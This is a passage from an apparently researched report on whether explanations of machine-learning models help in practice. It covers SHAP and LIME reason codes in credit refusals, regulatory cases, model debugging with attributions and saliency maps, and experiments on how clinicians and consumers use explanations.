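In the matching test, the researchers looked for another applicant with similar values on the four named inputs. If those inputs accounted for the refusal, the model should usually refuse the other applicant too. In the alteration test, they changed the four inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They also ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs.

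| How the four inputs were chosen | Complex models: matched applicants accepted | Complex models: refusals reversed by alteration | Logistic regression: matched applicants accepted | Logistic regression: refusals reversed by alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranking only harmful inputs | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP clearly did better than LIME, which was often little better than chance. LIME's local approximations may work poorly when the model is far from linear. On the logistic regression, LIME did better than SHAP in the alteration test.

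The results also depended on how the tools ranked inputs. Some ranked them by the size of their effect, whether it helped or hurt the applicant, and so could name a helpful input as a reason for refusal. With the worst SHAP tool of this kind, the complex models accepted 24% of matched applicants, compared with 6% for the worst SHAP tool that ranked only harmful inputs. Two of the three LIME versions also ranked inputs by absolute size, which may explain part of LIME's poor result.

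Zoldi, chief analytics officer of the software company FICO, has similarly written that LIME's explanations are wrong more than a third of the time, and argued that Shapley values can't explain an individual customer's result. The SHAP results count against the second claim, and FICO sells models that compete with the methods he criticised.

Even good tools gave different reasons for the same refusal. Pairs of SHAP tools that ranked only harmful inputs shared an average of 1.8 of their four inputs when they explained the same refusal by the same complex model. Pairs of LIME tools shared 0.3. Some of the differences were superficial, as when one tool listed a 30-day delinquency and another a 60-day one. After the researchers sorted inputs into 14 categories, the SHAP tools matched on 2.3 of the four, so two competent suppliers could still produce noticeably different letters.

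A tool could do well on the matching test by naming strong general predictors of default, even if other inputs mattered more for a particular applicant. The alteration test partly makes up for this, because the researchers also altered the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. The inputs named by the SHAP tools that ranked only harmful inputs beat these close substitutes every time. The study could not test the later steps. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so nobody could translate the results into reason codes.

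#### Reasons are not advice

Blattner and colleagues also asked companies to suggest changes that could get each refused applicant approved within a year. The law doesn't require such suggestions. For the logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes, which were enough for 80% of applicants. For the gradient-boosting model, they suggested an average of 62, and only 36% of applicants would have passed. One company reached 98% on that model, but with an average of 235 changes per person. Many of the suggested changes were larger than any one-year change the researchers had seen in the data.

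For about a third of applicants, none of the suggested changes involved an input listed among the four reasons for refusal. This can happen because the main reason may be something the applicant can't change, such as a bankruptcy. An applicant who treats the notice as a list of things to fix may therefore be disappointed. The tests used records, not people, so they don't show how often applicants correct an error or change their behaviour after reading a notice. Evidence that applicants do so would be the clearest sign that the explanations have practical effects as well as being routinely used.

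#### Attribution and discrimination

Lenders also use attribution to look for inputs that cause unequal results between groups. Some tools in the study identified such inputs reliably. But when the researchers followed companies' advice and removed a few of these inputs, the models became significantly less accurate and not significantly fairer. Automated searches for alternative models, which took fairness into account during training and didn't rely on explanations, worked better.

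CFPB examiners also reviewed credit-card lenders' models, according to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025). For most of those models, they used open-source automated methods to find alternatives that appeared to reduce disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

### Unchecked and inaccurate reasons

In the same publication, the CFPB described examinations of car-loan companies whose models sometimes used more than a thousand inputs. It faulted the companies for not validating that their methods for choosing reasons produced accurate results, which matches the difficulty that many practitioners reported in the surveys. Examiners told the companies to test those methods, and the companies changed their policies and sent in reports on their efforts. The CFPB did not name the companies or report how many of their notices were wrong.

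A Massachusetts case shows how the reasons given for refusing a loan can go wrong after a model has scored the applicant. According to DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), the student lender Earnest Operations reached a settlement worth $2.5 million with the state's attorney general, who made it public on 10 July 2025. The settlement also covered allegations of discrimination. Earnest denied all the allegations.

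The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* alleges that employees at the lender Earnest who refused applications by hand had to choose reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used, such as the loan default rate at the applicant's college, so employees chose another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it sometimes produced no specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the applicant had been refused without knowing how the model had reached its decision.

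One of Earnest's lending models had begun as a scorecard, with factors and weights chosen by people. A readable model is little help to an applicant if the lender's list of possible reasons for refusal leaves out the true one. The settlement requires Earnest to have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for credit decisions, and to be able to check the accuracy of every reason on every notice.

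### Glass-box lending models

Lenders can use a model that is easier to explain, such as a scorecard or an additive model. With a scorecard, they can read an applicant's lost points from the table. An additive model is more flexible because it gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so the first missed payment might lower an applicant's score more than the fifth. A lender can plot every curve and find the reasons for a refusal by the same subtraction that works for a scorecard.

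Monotonic constraints, a more limited measure, force a model's prediction to move in only one direction as an input rises, so an extra missed payment can never improve an applicant's score. One company in the FinRegLab study applied them to 187 of the 192 inputs in a gradient-boosting model. Such a model is still too large to read, and the lender still needs an attribution method, but the constraints make short reasons less misleading. If a notice lists only "number of recent credit inquiries", the applicant can safely assume there were too many.

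Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations is strongest for tabular data such as credit files, where she also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. Many different models often predict about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one is simple. Even with a readable model, the lender would have to choose a reference population and translate the results into reason codes.

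Lenders mainly reply that complex models predict better. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, whose authors include people from the card company Discover and several machine-learning firms, calls machine learning "a viable challenger" to traditional credit models. Better predictions could also benefit applicants, since a lender might approve reliable borrowers it would have refused using a cruder model.

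The FinRegLab study gives some support to both sides. It measured accuracy by AUC, the share of pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter in which the model gives the defaulter the higher risk. The logistic regression scored 0.820 and the gradient-boosting model 0.871, so the more complex model correctly ranked about five more pairs in every hundred. Complexity may not explain the whole difference, because the logistic regression had only 44 inputs.

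The companies' own six models scored between 0.844 and 0.871. They included the model with monotonic constraints and a 20-input model designed to be easier to interpret. Blattner and colleagues concealed which score belonged to which model, but even the lowest was 0.024 above the logistic regression, so both of these simpler models achieved at least 47% of the gradient-boosting model's gain over it. This suggests that a lender can get much of the benefit without the most complex model available, although the study was not designed to compare glass-box models with black boxes.

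Blattner and colleagues point out that in a model with hundreds of inputs, each one tends to make only a small difference. Even a perfectly accurate list of the top four reasons may therefore leave out most of what led to the refusal.

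## How explanations are used to debug models

Lenders can also compute attributions before launching a model, to look for faults in it rather than to explain why a loan was refused. Bhatt and colleagues found in their interviews that this kind of debugging was the main use of explanations.

### The debugging loop

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, planted a typical fault in a set of US census data. They trained models to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For 10% of the people who did, they replaced the real age with 38, the average for the whole dataset, which is a common way to fill in missing values. The predictions then spiked at age 38. An analyst could find and repair such a fault in five steps:

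1. The analyst notices surprisingly high scores for some people with ordinary jobs and little education.
2. Software computes attributions for those scores. Age raised them, and a plot of the attributions against age has a spike at 38.
3. The analyst guesses at the cause. If people really earned more at 38, those aged 37 and 39 should look similar, so a fault in the data is more likely.
4. The analyst tests the guess without using the attributions, by counting the people of each age and tracing where the extra 38-year-olds came from.
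5. The analyst marks the missing ages as missing, retrains the model and checks that the spike has gone.

The software does only the second step. It can't determine whether a spike is a fault, because that depends on what the data describe. In a model of who draws a pension, a sharp jump at 65 might be genuine.

Counting the ages is a simpler method that would also have exposed the planted fault. But the analyst would have to think of checking that column, and a dataset may have hundreds. The analyst can use the attribution to decide which column to look at first.

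### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example dates from the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

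The project also trained a model made of readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent asthma patients home without the care that had lowered their death rate.

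Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the team knew how to fix the networks' handling of asthma, for example by retraining them without that input. The team rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. It used logistic regression instead, which had learned the same pattern but let the researchers correct the asthma weight by hand.

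This was consequential use because a readable model changed which models the project was willing to try on patients. The networks were only candidates, so no deployed system changed. The team read a different model trained on the same data and inferred that the networks must have learned the same thing, without explaining the networks themselves.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on 14,199 patients from the original study. It showed the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably because they too received earlier or more aggressive care. A later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, suggests that the networks of the 1990s had learned the chest pain pattern too, but nobody knew because the rules didn't mention it. The new model's heart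 rate curve led to the discovery that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal.

An expert can repair an additive model by deleting or redrawing one curve. On these data the model was also slightly more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.843. But Caruana and colleagues analyzed old records, and they do not report that any hospital changed a model it was using because of their analysis.

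The asthma pattern is a fault only for some uses of the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model works well for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under their usual care. It needs repair only if doctors use it to choose that care. The curve is the same in both cases, so a person has to decide whether the pattern is a fault.

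### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published several models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks to see what they had learned. Like the earlier researchers, they took their negative and positive images from different sources, with 112,120 negatives from a single US hospital and 408 positives from scientific publications and websites. A network could therefore separate the two groups by any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut or a spurious cue.

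An ordinary test first revealed a problem when the networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. Saliency maps then suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

DeGrave and colleagues tested this suspicion by swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image. This changed the networks' output more than swapping random patches of the same size did. They also moved the collarbone area to the top border of the image, which raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. The networks had apparently learned to use differences in how patients were positioned in the two sources.

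In this case, the researchers already knew that the model failed, and the saliency maps gave them specific guesses about why, which they could then confirm by experiment. The maps could be even more useful when a model passes the ordinary test. DeGrave and colleagues found that some shortcuts, including the patient's position, also worked on X-rays from the other dataset, so a model that relied only on those would do well at a new hospital for the wrong reasons.

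DeGrave and colleagues studied their own replicas, so their discovery did not directly change a deployed system, but it did influence how some later developers tested their models. *“KAIZEN” method realizing implementation of deep-learning models for COVID-19 CT diagnosis*, which describes models intended for real hospitals, cites the warning from DeGrave and colleagues as a reason for adding saliency maps to the evaluation. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, saliency maps highlighted plausible areas of the lungs but also wires, tubes and annotations.

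Other developers have used such maps mainly for reassurance. *On the Use of Deep Learning for Imaging-Based COVID-19 Detection* notes that heat maps of four positive images highlight the lungs, and concludes that the model relies on the right parts of the image. *Densely attention mechanism based network for COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays* draws a similar conclusion from its maps. But some maps from the networks that DeGrave and colleagues trained also highlighted the lungs, even though those networks owed most of their performance to shortcuts. A few sensible-looking maps are therefore weak evidence without an experiment such as the marker swap.

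### Faults found inside companies

Bhatt and colleagues describe the experiences of several unnamed companies. One of them analysed video of drivers' faces. Its engineers used saliency maps to check that a smile detector relied on the mouth. A second model, meant to detect raised cheeks, also relied on the mouth instead of just the cheeks, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile.

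To limit such problems, the company trained separate networks to detect individual signs of drowsiness, such as closed eyes and yawning, and combined their outputs in a simple final model. This is close to consequential use, but Bhatt and colleagues don't say whether the cheek detector was in service or whether the maps alone prompted the new design.

The engineers could review the maps for one video, but not for 100 million frames. Averaging the maps would not help, since the same pixel can show a mouth in one frame and a window in the next. Shapley values for a credit model are easier to combine because each column means the same thing for every applicant. At financial institutions that worked with another company, risk analysts reviewed these values before launch to see whether the model used the inputs a person would use. These reviews were routine, but Bhatt and colleagues give no example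 of a fault they uncovered.

An insurance company had less success with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a prediction. The company hoped to find past drivers who resembled a given customer, but the method often picked out highly unusual drivers whose data influenced the predictions for everyone.

### How data scientists read the plots

Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with the altered census data. Six had an additive model and its curves, and five had a gradient-boosting model with SHAP plots. The researchers had prepared six problems and asked a question about each. Participants identified 2.5 of the six on average, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as identifying a problem.

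Even this may overstate how much people learned from the plots. Ten participants doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, and eight realised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model. Neither insight depends much on reading a plot correctly. The other four problems were faults in the data, such as the false ages and a category that appeared under three names. Participants noticed these faults only 11 times out of a possible 44.

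Some participants saw evidence of the fault and explained it away. One observed that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income, didn't know why, but decided that it made sense. Another compared averages in the data, found they agreed with the SHAP plot, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the comparison used the same false ages the model had learned from, so it could not have exposed the fault.

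In a follow-up survey of 197 people, the researchers gave about half of the participants manipulated plots that showed the least important inputs as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated it as no less ready for deployment. About two thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for deployment.

People with the additive model read their plots more accurately than people with SHAP and found the work less demanding. This favours glass-box models, although the two groups were also looking at different underlying models. Many participants skipped the third and fourth steps of the loop. Everyone had a tool, so the study does not show whether data scientists would have found more or fewer faults without one.

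### Saliency maps of randomised models

Even a careful reader can't debug a model with a saliency map that has little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on the model. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so the map should change. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorise them. This network could only guess on unseen images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

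Plain gradient maps passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, the method behind the reassuring COVID-19 heat maps. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the image, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that draws the outlines in a picture and needs no training.

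The results for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, were less clear. After partial randomisation, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph, but the pattern of positive and negative values had changed so much that its correlation with the original was close to zero. The method did respond to the model, but a person judging the map by eye could easily have missed this.

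*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the results of these checks depend on the images and the task. Its experiments used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures, because it highlighted the relevant object for the trained model and produced a visibly different map for a random one. This suggests that engineers should run the test on their own model and data instead of relying on a general list of good and bad methods. The test takes little compute, and some developers now run it on their own new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). A method that passes may still highlight the wrong parts of an image, because the test only checks whether its maps depend on the model.

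### Known and unknown shortcuts

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) shows that attribution methods can be useful for finding one kind of fault and nearly useless for another. The researchers trained a network on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. Given only the backgrounds, the network labelled sky as "bird" and bamboo as "dog" with 97% accuracy, and attribution methods correctly highlighted the backgrounds. But when the researchers trained a network with 10% of the labels wrong, the attribution maps for mislabelled pictures looked much the same as those from a network trained with the right labels.

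The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for models that identified dog breeds. Participants firmly rejected several faulty models, but mainly because they saw that the predicted breeds were wrong. They were less sure about a model that relied on the background, and some recommended it even though most said the map had not highlighted what they expected.

In those experiments, the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't know. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the images of one class, and confirmed that adding the same cue to other images usually changed the model's answer. An engineer who already suspected the tag could confirm it with maps of tagged images.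 The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

The maps also often highlighted the tag when the model did not use it, perhaps because lettering has sharp edges. On images without a tag, most methods produced noticeably different maps for the faulty model and a sound one. This difference is little help in practice, because an engineer who already had a sound model would not need to debug the faulty one.

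The researchers then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad averages saliency maps over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as "stripes", affects the output.

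| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had been warned and used TCAV. The ratings are somewhat more encouraging if an explanation only has to raise enough doubt to make an engineer investigate. Without an explanation or a warning, participants rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, their median rating of it was a point lower, although this is a rough measure. Influence functions didn't help them tell the two models apart.

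*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a direct reply that scores explanations differently and concludes that some may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. The two works disagree about how often explanations reveal such shortcuts. The answer probably depends on the shortcut, since an engineer can notice a visible tag but may miss a slight blur.

### When methods disagree

An engineer who runs two attribution methods on the same prediction may get different explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which two explanations disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against the refusal.

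The researchers then compared six methods on tables, text and images, and found that the amount of disagreement varied widely. On a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On photographs divided into large regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared about 95% of their top regions. But when two gradient-based methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, ranked individual pixels, the correlation between their rankings was only 0.001.

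Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct. Suppose a model adds ten points for any income above £20,000, and an applicant earns £50,000. A small change in income would not affect the score, so the gradient is zero. The Shapley value is positive if some people in the reference population earn less than £20,000, because it compares the applicant with that population. This difference may also explain a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in tabular data. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which also measures sensitivity to small changes, but disagreed with integrated gradients and another method that multiplies the gradient by the input's value.

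Few practitioners seem to choose between methods on these grounds. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and one of the gradient methods in 7%. Common reasons were that a method had a stronger theoretical basis or a more recent paper, that its explanation matched their intuition, or that people usually used it for tabular data.

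Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work. Seven followed personal rules, such as using a favourite method or one with good documentation, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. Engineers who choose by intuition may discard the explanation that points to a fault.

When explanation methods disagree, one response is to train models so that the methods agree more, as in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023). This could reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. For debugging, it is often better to treat each explanation as a separate guess and test both.

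### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes explanations as signals to use alongside other methods of debugging and validation. This is the best defence of attribution against the negative experiments. An explanation doesn't have to prove anything if it suggests a hypothesis that an engineer then tests by other means, because a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time the test took.

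The COVID-19 study supports this defence, since the maps led to guesses that the marker swap confirmed, and so do the lower ratings for the faulty model in the 2022 experiment. The defence also holds for false alarms. If a map highlights a hospital tag that the model doesn't use, the engineer can cover the tag, see that the prediction stays the same, and rule the tag out.

Missed faults are a bigger problem. When a map highlights the lungs, or an age plot seems to make sense, nobody has a reason to run a test. Many of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues did not investigate further. Even an engineer who uses explanations only to decide what to test can therefore be misled when they show no problem, and still has to run the ordinary checks, such as counting values in each column and testing on data from a new source.

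Engineers can miss fewer shortcuts by choosing carefully which inputs and classes to explain. Adebayo and colleagues advise using inputs that contain the suspected cue and explaining the class associated with it. If nobody suspects a particular cue, explaining some images from every hospital or scanner at least makes it more likely that one will appear among them. Engineers can also plant a shortcut in a copy of the model and see which explanation method reveals it. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023), faithfulness tests helped identify the method most likely to expose a planted shortcut.

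None of these experiments measured whether explanations make debugging faster. Kaur and colleagues gave every participant a tool, and Krishna and colleagues asked which explanation people would rely on. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues included people without explanations, but asked them to rate a model rather than repair it. To measure the time saved, researchers would have to give engineers the same faulty model, let only some of them use attributions, and record how long each group took to find and fix the cause.

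## Whether explanations help clinicians, staff and consumers decide

Doctors, salespeople and loan applicants, unlike engineers, usually can't test an explanation by experimenting on the model. They see a prediction about one case, perhaps with an explanation, and have to decide whether to accept the prediction.

### From reading an explanation to a better decision

An explanation can improve a decision only if the user reads and understands it. It must then make the user more willing to follow the model when the model is right and less willing when it is wrong. Finally, the user's decisions must be better than they would have been with the prediction alone.

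Researchers can measure each of these links. Clicks show whether people open an explanation, and comprehension questions show whether they understand it. Questionnaires about trust are common, but they don't show whether people trust the model at the right times. To measure that, researchers separately count how often people follow correct and incorrect predictions, as in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Following too many incorrect predictions is called over-reliance. For the last link, *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) subtracts people's average accuracy without an explanation from their average accuracy with one.

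Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance. For a yes-or-no decision:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

An explanation that only persuades users to follow a model more often can look useful in an experiment if the model is accurate. Suppose a user follows 80% of a model's correct predictions and overrules 50% of its incorrect ones, and a persuasive explanation changes those figures to 85% and 35%. If the model is right 90% of the time, the user's accuracy rises from 77% to 80%, even though the user catches fewer mistakes. If the model is right only 60% of the time, the same explanation lowers the user's accuracy from 68% to 65%.

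With the more accurate model, this user would have done even better by accepting every prediction. Some researchers therefore also test whether people with an AI's help do better than the AI alone.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested these links in an experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without advice, six with a model's ratings, and one with the opinion of an imaginary colleague.

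The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to also see explanations, shown as heat maps of the X-rays. Some ratings came from an ordinary model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. The heat maps for biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. The researchers meant these maps to be obviously wrong, and expected clinicians to notice the errors and ignore the predictions.

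Without AI, the clinicians judged correctly 73% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The heat maps therefore reduced this loss by only about a fifth, and the difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians who saw the biased predictions lost accuracy mainly because they diagnosed more diseases that the patients did not have.

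Jabbour attributes the failure to clinicians having to understand what an explanation means. A clinician who sees a coloured patch over the ribs still has to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age. The experiment can't show whether the clinicians misread the maps, ignored them, or understood them and trusted the model anyway. The participants were also younger than average and answered a web survey rather than treating patients.

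Explanations added little in another medical experiment, in which the model was not deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The increase from adding the saliency map was not statistically significant.

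The same review covers studies that looked only at earlier steps, such as whether people understand and trust an explanation. In one, 118 people without medical expertise compared explanation methods, and counterfactual explanations did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another, 97 clinicians rated saliency maps highly for understandability and trustworthiness. Neither result shows that explanations make diagnoses more accurate. The reviewers rated only eight studies, or 15.7% of those they assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

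### The dispute over explaining single patients

Two years before the JAMA experiment, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors should not rely on explanations for individual patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise the argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* before replying to it. Users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single prediction is sensible, so they rely on unjustified intuition. For example, if a map highlights a kidney, a doctor may assume the model recognised the kidney when it actually responded to something else in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues thought explanations could still be useful for studying a model's behaviour in general.

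In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that people tend to over-trust AI when they believe it can do something they can't, or when they expect it to reduce a risk. Both conditions are common in hospitals. In Ghassemi's research, medical experts rated advice as less reliable if they believed it came from an AI, but that advice influenced their decisions just as much as advice from a person. Ghassemi proposed telling doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because it was trained on data from a different population, and using explanations to audit models.

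Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. An entry in a health record has a meaning, so if an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level and body mass index, a clinician may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense. The pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as protective supports this reply, because a doctor who read "asthma lowered this patient's risk" would have good reason to object. But an explanation that highlights a sensible input can still mislead, because the model might use glucose in the wrong way and the clinician would see only that glucose had mattered.

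Cinà and colleagues also accept that users misread explanations, but they consider this a reason for better training. They point out that researchers often misuse *p*-values too, and nobody concludes that statistics should do without significance tests. They add that clinicians who report odd explanations for individual patients could help developers find faults that affect many patients.

Some critics would rather test whether a medical AI works than require explanations of its outputs, since doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Cinà and colleagues reply that hospitals can demand both. Explanations could also save the cost of some clinical trials by exposing an implausible model beforehand. But this is a reason for developers to use explanations, and Ghassemi and colleagues did not object to that use.

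Ethicists are similarly divided. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* reviews 44 publications about AI that supports medical decisions. In 27 of them, the authors argue that explainability is not an ethical requirement, although some make exceptions for particular contexts. In the other 17, they argue that it is. A common argument against the requirement is that people already accept medical decisions that nobody can fully explain, so demanding more of AI would be a double standard.

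*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects replies to the complaint that explanations oversimplify. One is that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, yet it helps people understand real gases. The comparison is imperfect because physicists know when the gas law stops working, whereas doctors have no such guide for a heat map.

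### What authorised medical devices show their users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical AI as devices. According to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier. None of the listed devices used generative AI.

The closest thing to a count of explanations covers a smaller group. In *The clinician-AI interface*, McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024) examined 104 products for interpreting medical images, all cleared by the FDA between January 2016 and October 2023. They counted anything that could help a clinician understand a prediction as an explanation, including a box drawn around a suspected tumour. Even under this broad definition, more products offered no explanation than offered any one type.

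This is mainly because 59% of the products were triage software, which flags a suspicious scan for earlier reading but does not mark the suspected problem on the image. A clinician then reads the scan in the usual way, so an explanation might add little.

Among products that offered an explanation, showing the location of a finding was by far the most common approach. Five products described findings in words, such as "round", and five gave measurements. One showed similar images from its training data. McNamara and colleagues found no product with counterfactual explanations, although these are popular in research.

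Malcom and Smith write that the FDA asks developers in its guidance to make a model's logic transparent or explainable, so clinicians can review the reasoning. But the FDA has cleared many products that give no reasons for their output. McNamara and colleagues report that the main study the agency requires for triage software tests how accurate the AI is by itself. A company can therefore get such a product cleared without showing that clinicians understand its output or make better decisions with it.

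### Consumers judging credit decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Financial Conduct Authority, tested explanations of an algorithm's lending decisions on 8,860 British adults. Participants imagined themselves as five loan applicants in turn. For each, they saw a profile, the lender's decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They knew the algorithm could make mistakes and earned money for correct answers.

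The researchers had built the algorithm, a simple decision tree, from real credit files. It decided two of the cases correctly and wrongly rejected the other three applicants. In the first rejection, it used a debt collection record that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In the second, it relied entirely on debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it ignored other relevant information, including an income of £280,000.

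Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with its source and the average for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used it. A second group saw which inputs the algorithm considered, how important they were and whether they helped or hurt. A third group saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw the combination plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the control group's results, then how far each other group differed from them in percentage points.

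| | Control: data only | Inputs and importance | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Challenged the decision based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the decision based on one input | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the decision that ignored relevant inputs | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Knew which input mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
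| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned how the algorithm worked were better at naming its most important input, more confident, and more likely to think they had enough information, but they also accepted more bad decisions. A company that tested its explanations only with a comprehension quiz or a satisfaction survey would therefore have picked explanations that worsened people's judgement.

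Belton and colleagues suggest that describing the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether the lender followed it and forget to ask whether the logic is good. Consistent with this, the share of people who challenged the decision based on one input fell from 71% to 59% when the researchers added the exact rule to the combined explanation.

The difference may also have arisen because the control explanation listed every available input beside the average for past applicants, while the others listed only the inputs that the algorithm used. The control explanation may therefore have drawn more attention to an unusually high income that the algorithm did not use. Every participant saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether having an explanation is better than having none.

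The average also depends on the mix of cases. Three of the five decisions were wrong, and the explanations made no significant difference to how people judged the two correct ones. If fewer decisions had been wrong, the average loss would have been smaller. If all the mistakes had involved false data, two of the three fuller explanations would have helped slightly.

That last result matters for the American refusal notices, which also list the inputs that counted against an applicant. An applicant who reads "debt collection account" and has never had one knows that something is wrong, but the notice helps much less when the data are correct and the lender's model is poor.

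### LinkedIn's explanations for sales teams
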